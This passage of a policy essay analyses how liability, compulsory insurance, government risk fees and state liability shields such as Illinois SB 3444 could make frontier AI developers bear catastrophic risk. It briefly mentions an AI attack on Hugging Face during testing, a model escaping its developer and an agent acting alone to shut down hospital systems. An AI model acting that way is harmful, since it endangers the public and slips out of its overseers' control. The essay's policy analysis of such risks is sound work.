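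Sending money to a fund also gives both parties a reason to settle. If the trial participants sued under a law like Iowa's, each would keep at most $5 million of the $20 million in punitive damages. A participant would do better to settle for $6 million than to win in court, and the developer would save $14 million. If all 100 settled on those terms, the developer would pay $600 million instead of about $2 billion, and the safety fund would receive nothing. Sharkey lists collusive settlements among the dangers of such schemes. A statute could reduce the danger by giving the fund a share of any settlement, but it would have to leave plaintiffs enough to justify hiring experts to prove that a catastrophe had been possible.

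## Compulsory insurance and the state as last insurer

Punitive damages for a near miss come too late if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. An insurance requirement would make developers pay before anything went wrong. Under Weil's proposal, the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and investors' capital could replace a policy.

### How the requirement would work

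Suppose tests show that a new model could shut down a hospital network, and the law requires $10 billion of cover for a model with that ability. The process might run as follows:

1. The developer applies to insurers, who examine the model, its safeguards and the company's security.
2. One insurer estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole policy. Its expected payout is $100 million, so it quotes $130 million to allow for its costs and profit.
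3. The developer can pay, or try to lower the price by showing that the model is safer than the insurer thinks.
4. If no insurer will sell a policy and investors won't put up $10 billion, the developer cannot deploy the model.

The amount of cover depends on how much harm the model could do, while the premium also depends on how likely that harm is. A very capable model with good safeguards would need a large policy but might get it at a low rate.

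Insurance replaces a possible future loss of $10 billion with a certain payment of $130 million this year. This matters most for developers that underestimate the danger. A developer that put the risk at 0.1 per cent would expect to lose only $10 million, but would still have to pay the insurer's price. Managers also have less reason to ignore a rare disaster when its cost appears in this year's accounts, as Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the study.

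An insurance requirement that began only at deployment would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models. A legislature could instead require developers to have insurance before they train or test a sufficiently powerful model.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would halve the risk in the example. If the insurer can verify this, it can cut the premium by at least $50 million, and the developer will buy the safeguard. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, the premium stays the same and the developer saves nothing by buying it.

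Insurers limit moral hazard by inspecting their clients, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover those that don't meet certain standards. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer had used up its own assets, so the developer would still have everything it owned at stake.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers prefer risks with plenty of past data, losses independent of one another, and a limit on how much any one event can cost. House fires meet these conditions fairly well, but AI catastrophes don't easily meet any of them.

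Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate an average loss, and a model released this year may behave quite differently from last year's. They can work around the missing data by modelling how a loss would happen, as they do for hurricanes and epidemics, but they usually charge more when they are unsure of the result.

Losses are harder to insure when they can all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year, and almost never more than $130 million. If instead all the businesses use the same AI model and a single flaw would hit them all, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available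 at all times. Frontier developers are also few, so an insurer cannot spread the risk of a catastrophe over thousands of clients.

Insurers can limit what they pay under a policy, however large the harm. Trout finds that the largest liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and that no company seems able to get more than about $20 billion in coverage by combining policies. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital. Paying for a $1 trillion AI disaster would leave almost none of it for hurricanes and car crashes.

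Insurers don't cover harm that a policyholder intends, but a policy could cover a developer whose carelessness helped a terrorist. The insurer would then have to predict how criminals will behave, which is hard because they change their methods when defences improve.

These conditions are matters of degree. Insurers cover nuclear plants despite having very little data on serious accidents, but they strictly limit what they pay, and they needed government help to start.

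### The retreat from AI risks

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so policyholders could argue that AI losses were covered. Courts tend to interpret an ambiguous policy in the policyholder's favour. Trout reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI harms that had occurred by 2025, such as losses from chatbots' false statements.

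Insurers have since begun to exclude these harms. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them as preparing to do so. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has written a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability (CGL) policies, which cover ordinary businesses for injuries and property damage. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and found no replacement coverage from "admitted" (state-licensed) insurers. By September, the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

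By November, AI exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions policies, which cover faulty professional work (Lucas 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Most insurers still have no wording on AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes 2026).

Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. According to her interview with Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the point, but if the figure is even roughly right, insurers can't make AI safer by reusing the checklists they give clients to prevent hacking.

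Correlated losses are a large part of the worry about insuring AI. In November 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could afford to pay $400 million or $500 million to one company whose AI had gone wrong, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Some companies now sell policies specifically for AI. Trout lists startups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and his own employer, along with the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. But as of late 2025, these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products. Ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophe from advanced AI.

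In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026), of the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes four government measures to build up the market for AI insurance. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, whereas Weil wants it to stop the release of models that nobody can show to be safe. Cheap and plentiful cover would help with everyday harm, but an insurer can hold back a dangerous model only if it is willing to refuse to insure its developer.

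### The Price-Anderson Act

American utilities faced a similar shortage in the 1950s and largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act made operators buy as much cover as private insurers would sell, which was $60 million at first, and the government promised to pay up to another $500 million. Congress later phased out that promise and made the industry provide the money instead. In 2024, Congress renewed the Act until 2065. The table shows who would now pay for an accident at a large commercial reactor.

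| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurer | $500 million |
| From $500 million to about $16.3 billion | The owners of all large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | No fixed amount |

Victims of a serious release of radiation from a nuclear plant do not have to prove that the operator was careless. The plant's insurance also pays for claims against other companies involved, such as suppliers, so victims do not need to work out which company was at fault.

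In a $10 billion accident, the private insurer would pay $500 million and owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the failed reactor would owe the same amount for it as the owner of a perfectly run one. Owners would pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $166 million per reactor would take about seven years. This arrangement is good at raising money for victims, but it gives an individual operator little financial reason to prevent a very large accident.

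The first layer does more for safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that provides it, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that perform badly. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

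Even this well-informed insurer has kept its exposure small. The original $60 million would be worth roughly $700 million today, so private cover for each site has fallen in real terms.

The nuclear industry's shared layer would be much harder to copy for AI, because there are few frontier developers. If five companies each owed $166 million, they would raise only $830 million. To match nuclear operators' $15.8 billion, each would have to promise more than $3 billion.

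### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear rules to frontier AI. They would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). For these events, the developer's liability would be:

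- Strict, although the developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the event or had failed to limit the damage.
- Exclusive. Only the developer would be liable, and not the businesses that used its model. Insurers would not have to hold money against claims under dozens of policies for the same event, so they could offer the developer more.
- Capped. The developer would owe nothing above a fixed amount. Trout doesn't choose a figure, but thinks a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than to take more care.

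Developers would have to insure this liability. Otherwise, the most confident developers, who may be the most dangerous, could go without insurance.

Exclusive liability simplifies claims, but a hospital that carelessly gave an AI agent control of its drug pumps would escape liability if the resulting disaster was large enough for the rule to apply. Trout responds that developers can generally reduce the risk most cheaply, and that users can do less as models become more autonomous. This argument is more convincing for a model that escapes from its developer than for one that a customer has connected to dangerous equipment.

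### Government insurance for the rest

Private insurance would leave the largest losses uncovered. Governments often pay for such losses anyway, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let an essential industry collapse. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Trout proposes that the government insure these losses openly and charge developers in advance. Every developer that trained a model above a set level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, even if the model was never released.

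Take a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and suppose private law caps the developer's liability at $200 billion. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cap, a fee equal to the government's expected payment would be

*p* × (*L* − *C*)

which is 0.1 per cent of $800 billion, or $800 million. For the risk of human extinction, the fee would work as a tax on danger rather than as insurance.

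A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be. To estimate how likely each one is, it would survey experts, including the developers, about once a year. It might ask how likely a particular disaster is within a given period if somebody trains a model with a given amount of computing power.

Nobody can check the answers against the truth, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents answer the question and also predict what others will answer. They earn more if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score for an answer is

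ln(actual share of respondents giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster is above 0.1 per cent. On average, respondents predict that 20 per cent will say yes, but 30 per cent do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will suspect that some others have seen similar ones, and will therefore expect more "yes" answers than less informed people predict. The expert then does best by answering honestly, as long as most other respondents are honest too.

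Developers have a reason to understate the danger, since low estimates mean low fees. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. If the agency ignored those answers, a developer might instead exaggerate the danger to make its rivals pay more. Trout would therefore survey far more independent experts than developers. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and forbid respondents from polling the experts shortly before the official survey.

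These measures could get experts to answer honestly, but if most of them share the same mistaken view of a new danger, the survey result will be mistaken too. In nuclear power, insurers did better than the official experts partly because they had their own money at stake.

The fee may also fail to reward a careful developer. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to reduce risk in other ways. A fee that depended only on computing power would have the same fault. If one developer halved the risk from its models, the experts might slightly lower their estimate for the whole industry, and its rivals would get most of the benefit. The survey would need to cover each developer's safeguards, and many outsiders would have to be given enough information to judge them.

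Trout would use the fees to help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money to those with several backers. Under the formula he proposes, called quadratic financing, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. This would help fund research that benefits every developer but none would pay for alone, provided companies didn't secretly agree to back each other's projects.

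Existing government insurance is not an encouraging precedent. Trout acknowledges that the federal flood programme has struggled to set prices, and that the terrorism programme created after the 11 September 2001 attacks does not try to charge according to risk. The terrorism programme collects money only after an attack, and there is evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes abroad have.

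### When insurers reduce risk

Requiring insurance makes developers safer only if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout's 2025 study examines when this happens. He argues that insurers can improve safety the most where accidents are rare and very large and the victims are strangers. Strangers can't take their business elsewhere, and companies tend to neglect disasters that none of them has experienced.

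The evidence on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks has reduced accidents. Trout also cites research on Texas by the economist Judson Boomhower. After the state began requiring oil and gas producers to buy bonds to cover environmental damage, some small producers with poor records left the industry, and environmental problems declined.

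Car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Such cooperation is unusual because competitors can also use the safety research an insurer pays for, and a client the insurer has paid to make safer may leave for a cheaper policy. A single insurer for the whole industry keeps more of the benefit from such spending.

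Who owns the insurer also seems to matter. American Nuclear Insurers was already covering American plants when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards the operators realised that one company's accident could ruin them all, so they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. A company must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance. Once, when a plant's owner didn't heed the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the owner's board and the federal regulator, which helped force out two of the owner's senior executives. Trout regards this as one of the best examples of an industry regulating itself, though federal regulators could always step in if it failed.

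Insurers have a mixed record of predicting disasters. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped well with Covid-19, but business-interruption insurers had not thought about long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then withdrew cover or raised prices so sharply that O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Governments were no better at predicting either disaster. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger once they recognise it, even with poor data, but do badly with dangers they haven't imagined.

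Cyber insurers have charged enough overall to cover claims, but Schwarcz and Wolff found little sign that they improved anyone's security. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims that year were only 32.4 per cent of premiums. Insurers also protected themselves by excluding many kinds of catastrophe, and similar exclusions would defeat the purpose of requiring AI developers to insure.

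Negligence law may encourage liability insurers to help clients avoid blame instead of preventing harm, because either one cuts the insurers' costs. If courts judge care by industry practice, a single insurer covering the whole industry also has a reason to oppose better safety methods, because they would raise the standard of care for all its clients. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best with clear and strict liability.

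### A requirement for frontier developers

Trout argued in 2024 that developers' inability to pay was a main reason to require insurance, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. Insurers could offer at most about $20 billion in coverage, and companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay that themselves. Startups might not have been able to, but the leading ones have become much richer since he collected his figures in mid-2025. He now thinks the larger problems are the race for customers, overconfidence, research that rivals can copy, and the damage that one company's disaster would do to the whole industry.

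To support this, he suggests that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in case of a major accident. But if he is right, a premium of a few hundred million dollars probably wouldn't change their behaviour either. The insurer's power to inspect a model and refuse cover would then matter much more than its prices.

Trout compares two ways of designing the requirement:

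| | Weaker design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes that the insurer may not exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no such subsidiaries |

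Insurers would have to study the danger before selling policies under the stronger design, because a single accident could cost one of them $2 billion. The weaker design would let them sell small policies and wait to see what claims came in. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of that amount, while ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the amount covered. Trout expects almost nobody to sell a policy above about $500 million.

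Trout would solve the shortage by encouraging frontier developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government would make insurers create a joint pool and charge developers more. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) also argues for a mutual, which would enforce standards, have companies review each other's incidents, and share the cost of safety research. Dattani co-founded the company that employs Trout, so the two endorsements are not independent.

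A mutual would bring together the people who know most about frontier models and give each company a stake in its rivals' safety. It would also let those companies decide whether a new competitor could get the insurance it needed to operate. If all of them wanted to take the same risk, perhaps to stay ahead of China, there would be no outside owner to object. A government regulator would need to review refusals of coverage and set minimum standards.

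Trout and Weil disagree about whether developers should be allowed to insure themselves. Weil would allow it if investors supplied enough capital, reasoning that investors with that much to lose will be cautious. Trout would not allow a developer to use its own insurance subsidiary, because no outsider would then examine the risk. Trout's rule is better suited to overconfident developers, because their investors may be just as optimistic.

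### Weil's objection to a cap

Weil's objection to the Price-Anderson Act, that it relieves companies of the losses that most need preventing, also applies to Trout's cap. Weil wants AI developers to bear the risk of the largest disasters themselves or through private insurers.

Trout replies that a developer's assets already limit its liability in practice, so a cap set well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at risk than unlimited liability does now. He also argues that without a cap, premiums for such large and uncertain losses would be prohibitive.

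The developer in the earlier example has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $300 million precaution would halve that chance. Premiums and fees in the table are assumed to equal the expected loss and to fall when the developer takes the precaution.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost | Saving from the precaution | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
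| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| Unlimited liability, plus $20 billion of insurance once its assets run out | $120 million | $60 million | No |
| Liability capped at $200 billion and fully covered | $200 million | $100 million | No |
| The same cap, plus a government fee for the other $800 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

Trout is right that the cap can improve on unlimited liability, which is mostly theoretical for a loss this large. But Weil is right that the cap leaves out most of the risk, and the developer buys the precaution only if it also pays the government's fee. A legislature that adopted the cap without the fee would give developers free protection from losses above $200 billion. The third arrangement is also unrealistic, because $200 billion is ten times what private insurers seem able to provide.

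Insurers need a limit on what they themselves must pay, but a policy can set that limit without the law capping the developer's liability. American states make drivers buy a fixed amount of liability insurance, often $25,000 or $50,000 for one person's injuries, but a driver who causes more harm still owes the rest. A law could likewise require AI developers to buy $20 billion of cover and leave them liable for everything above it.

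Trout's argument is much stronger if the law requires insurance for the full cost of a possible catastrophe. No insurer will sell a $1 trillion policy, and hardly any developer could raise that much capital, so the requirement would amount to a ban on the models concerned. Weil's rule allows that outcome for a model nobody will insure. Trout thinks stopping AI development for lack of insurance would defeat the purpose, and wants the government to help create the missing market. If legislators instead set the requirement at the $20 billion that private insurers might supply, 98 per cent of a $1 trillion loss would remain uninsured.

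## Liability shields, safe harbours and federal override of state law

Trout would cap what a developer owes for a catastrophe only if the developer insured itself up to the cap and paid the government for the risk above it. Other proposals would require much less of developers in exchange for a liability shield, a law that bars or limits claims people could otherwise bring. Congress could also protect developers indirectly by overriding the state tort law under which most victims sue.

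### Four kinds of protection

Four legal devices are easy to confuse:

- Full immunity bars a claim however badly the defendant behaved. Section 230 comes close to this for claims about other people's posts.
- A safe harbour bars a claim if the defendant met conditions listed in advance, such as publishing a safety plan.
- A compliance defence bars a claim if the defendant obeyed the rules that a regulator set for the product.
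- A cap on damages allows the claim but limits the payment, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents.

A defendant must meet conditions to qualify for either a safe harbour or a compliance defence. For a compliance defence, the conditions are a regulator's rules, which normally aim to make the product safe enough to sell. But a legislature can make a safe harbour depend on almost any condition, including paperwork.

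Suppose a strictly liable developer has $100 billion in assets. Its model has a 10 per cent chance of doing $500 million of everyday harm and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A $10 million precaution would halve the everyday risk, and a separate $40 million precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe. The table shows how much each precaution would save the developer in expected damages.

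| Rule | Saving from the everyday precaution | Saving from the catastrophe precaution | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $25 million | $50 million | Both |
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |
| Safe harbour for catastrophes, with its conditions already met | $25 million | Nothing | The everyday precaution |
| Compliance defence for all harm | Nothing, unless the rules require it | Nothing, unless the rules require it | Whatever the rules require |
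| Cap of $20 billion | $25 million | $10 million | The everyday precaution |

The catastrophe precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm for $40 million, so society loses a great deal when the developer skips it.

A well-designed safe harbour could encourage precautions better than ordinary strict liability does. Suppose the catastrophe precaution cost $90 million. A strictly liable developer would refuse it, because it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $50 million. If the safe harbour required the precaution, taking it would save the developer the whole $100 million it expected to pay, so the developer would take it. Negligence has the same advantage over strict liability when a company can't pay in full. But if the safe harbour requires only a safety plan that costs $2 million to write, the developer will write the plan and skip the precaution.

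### How Illinois SB 3444 would work

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026. Suppose that terrorists use a model to make a biological weapon and the victims sue its developer. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the court would ask:

1. Was it a frontier model? The developer must have trained it with more than 10^26 operations or spent more than $100 million on computing power.
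2. Was the harm large enough, with at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage?
3. Did it come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from crime-like conduct by a model acting alone?
4. Did the developer cause the harm intentionally or recklessly? If it did, it loses its protection.
5. Had the developer published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its tests when it released the model?

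A developer that satisfied the court on every point would owe nothing, whether the victims claimed negligence, a defective product or strict liability. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that carelessly left a hole in its safeguards would keep its protection.

The last condition is easy to meet. The protocol has to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the precautions don't have to be adequate. The developer has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so on a literal reading it could stop monitoring for misuse after release. It needs neither document if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the new model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated.

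A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models, even if they did badly. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, so it might have qualified without doing anything new.

### Liability that stops at 100 victims

SB 3444 would remove liability only for very large harms, so it would not affect everyday suits. The Raines could still sue OpenAI over their son's death, and the attack on Hugging Face was far below the bill's thresholds.

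Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, shuts down several hospitals' computers, and a court would award $10 million for each death. If 99 patients die and nobody else is seriously hurt, the developer owes $990 million, but if one more patient dies, it owes nothing. The developer's lawyers would then want to show that the model had hurt more people, while the victims' lawyers would try to keep the number down. The bill doesn't define a serious injury, so the two sides could dispute which injuries count. It also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer might try to add several smaller attacks together.

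The shield matters less for the worst disasters, because a developer with $100 billion could pay only a tenth of a $1 trillion award anyway. It is most harmful when damages fall between $1 billion and $100 billion, because the developer could otherwise pay victims in full. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 billion of harm, a strictly liable developer has an expected liability of $500 million and would spend up to $250 million to halve the risk. With the shield, it would spend only what the conditions require.

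The bill would also make the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses hard to defend in Illinois. A plaintiff hurt in a small accident could still sue, but a court could hardly make the developer pay for risking a catastrophe when it would owe nothing for the catastrophe itself.

The shield would not cover some very large disasters. If a criminal directed a model throughout an attack on the power grid and 500 people died, the victims could sue, because the attack would involve neither a listed weapon nor a model acting alone. It is hard to see why a developer should be liable for that attack but not for an equally deadly one with nerve gas.

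Illinois can change only its own law. Courts often apply the law of the place where a person was hurt, so a victim in Indiana might still have a claim. Illinois has about 4 per cent of the American population, and the bill mattered mostly as a possible model for other states and Congress.

### OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite sides

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like it focus on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them, according to Quartz (2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the company, argued for a federal framework rather than a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill fitted that aim because it would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. PPC Land saw OpenAI's support as a shift from mostly resisting restrictive bills to promoting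 an unusually permissive one.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as reported by Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. That description overstates the bill's protection, since everyday suits would continue and a reckless developer would still be liable. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law usually ignores a defendant's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous. Courts have not yet put AI in that category, but the bill would protect developers even from negligence claims, which they already face.

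Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would require large developers to write and follow a safety plan good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and to pay for an outside audit every year. They could not use or release a model that posed such a risk. Operators of popular chatbots would need a similar plan for protecting children.

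SB 3261 requires chatbot companies to plan for the risk that a model causes a child's death, injury or severe distress, and to report deaths and injuries. Only the state attorney general can collect penalties for violations. Munis's description of developers as liable under the Act for these harms is therefore too strong. A bereaved family would still need to bring an ordinary tort claim, though a violation of the Act could help to prove negligence.

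Neither bill got out of committee that spring. The Illinois General Assembly's legislative record, *SB3444* (2026), shows three deadline extensions before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. PRIA's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, lists SB 3261 as still in committee.

Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. It passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it, according to the Daily Herald. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 3261, also led SB 315 through the Senate and compared AI to the "Wild Wild West", the Illinois Senate Democrats reported.

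| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
| Outside audits | Optional | Yearly | Required |
| Top penalty per violation for a large developer | None stated | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Effect on tort claims | Bars many of the largest | Doesn't restrict them | Expressly preserves them |
| Outcome | Returned to Assignments | Stuck in committee | Became law |

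The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* does not let anyone sue merely because a developer broke the Act, but it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law" either. It may even help plaintiffs, because a large developer must keep the full audit report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The state's copy is exempt from public records requests, but that exemption would not by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

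### The RISE Act and tools for professionals

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability for errors its product makes when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model, including the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. A developer that was reckless or committed deliberate misconduct would lose the protection.

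The RISE Act is almost the reverse of SB 3444. It would remove some everyday claims but have little effect on claims over catastrophes, because it covers AI used by professionals serving clients, not AI used by terrorists. Victims could still sue the professional. If a doctor relies on software that misses a tumour, for example, the patient can still bring a malpractice claim, and doctors usually have insurance.

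Doctors and hospitals, unlike a stranger hurt by a rogue agent, can demand better software, and they would then have a reason to do so. Suppose a diagnostic tool's errors cost hospitals $30 million a year in malpractice awards, and $10 million of retraining would halve that cost. Hospitals would save $15 million in the first year alone, so they should be willing to pay for the retraining. This incentive works if they can compare products, which is why the required documentation matters.

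The case for shielding AI developers and leaving liability with the professional depends on the professional being able to catch the software's errors. This is a weak assumption when the software is right much more often than the doctor, because a doctor who overrules it will usually be wrong. A malpractice claim may then fail because relying on the software was reasonable, and with the developer shielded, the patient would get no compensation.

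### What California's SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat, California's attorney general could have sued for penalties and damages, including punitive damages. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so up to $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. Victims would have kept their existing claims but gained no new ones.

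A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer with a weak plan could have lost its case even if it had followed the plan. Under SB 3444, that developer would win as long as it had followed the plan faithfully until release.

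OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and called for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, a call it later repeated in Illinois. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. California's SB 53, passed the next year, kept the idea of published safety plans but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

### When federal law overrides a tort claim

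Tort law is state law, so Congress can override it. Lawyers call this preemption. Whether a federal statute bars a tort claim can depend on a word or two in the statute's text.

Whether a federal safety statute blocks state tort suits can depend on its wording. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. Federal law barred states from imposing safety "requirements" on medical devices beyond the federal ones. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a tort duty is a requirement, so the Riegels could not sue over a design that regulators had approved. In 2002, however, the Court had allowed a suit against the maker of a boat engine whose propeller had killed a woman. The boating statute barred any state "law or regulation" on safety that differed from the federal rules, and the Court held that this phrase did not cover tort claims.

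Drafters can add a savings clause to preserve state claims, but it may not be enough. Federal car safety law had one when Alexis Geier sued Honda because her 1987 car had no airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim in 2000 because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict for Geier would have punished Honda for its choice.

Federal control of safety does not always end tort liability. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear power, but in 1984 the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law for the plutonium contamination of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker. Congress could likewise take over the regulation of frontier AI and leave injured people free to sue under state law, but writing that right to sue into the statute would be much safer.

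### Bessent and Sacks against a shield

*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in September 2026 that the government would not give AI companies a liability shield. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. He also accused the companies of admitting a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world while asking to escape liability for it. A few days earlier, Senator Hawley had accused AI executives of seeking an antitrust exemption. Such an exemption would not stop an injured person from suing them.

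David Sacks argues that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, but he told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agrees that developers should be liable, but he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation (*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, 2026).

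Marcus has the stronger argument. Bessent's position would preserve every existing tort claim, unlike SB 3444, but it would not fill the gaps in those claims. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company may still be unable to recover purely economic losses, and nobody could collect damages after the extinction Bessent was talking about.

The administration has used other measures alongside liability. Eastland reports that its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers on 9 October that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, though the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. In a December 2025 executive order, the president had already directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot abolish a state's tort law by executive order, so a general override would need legislation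 from Congress.

### The federal drafts

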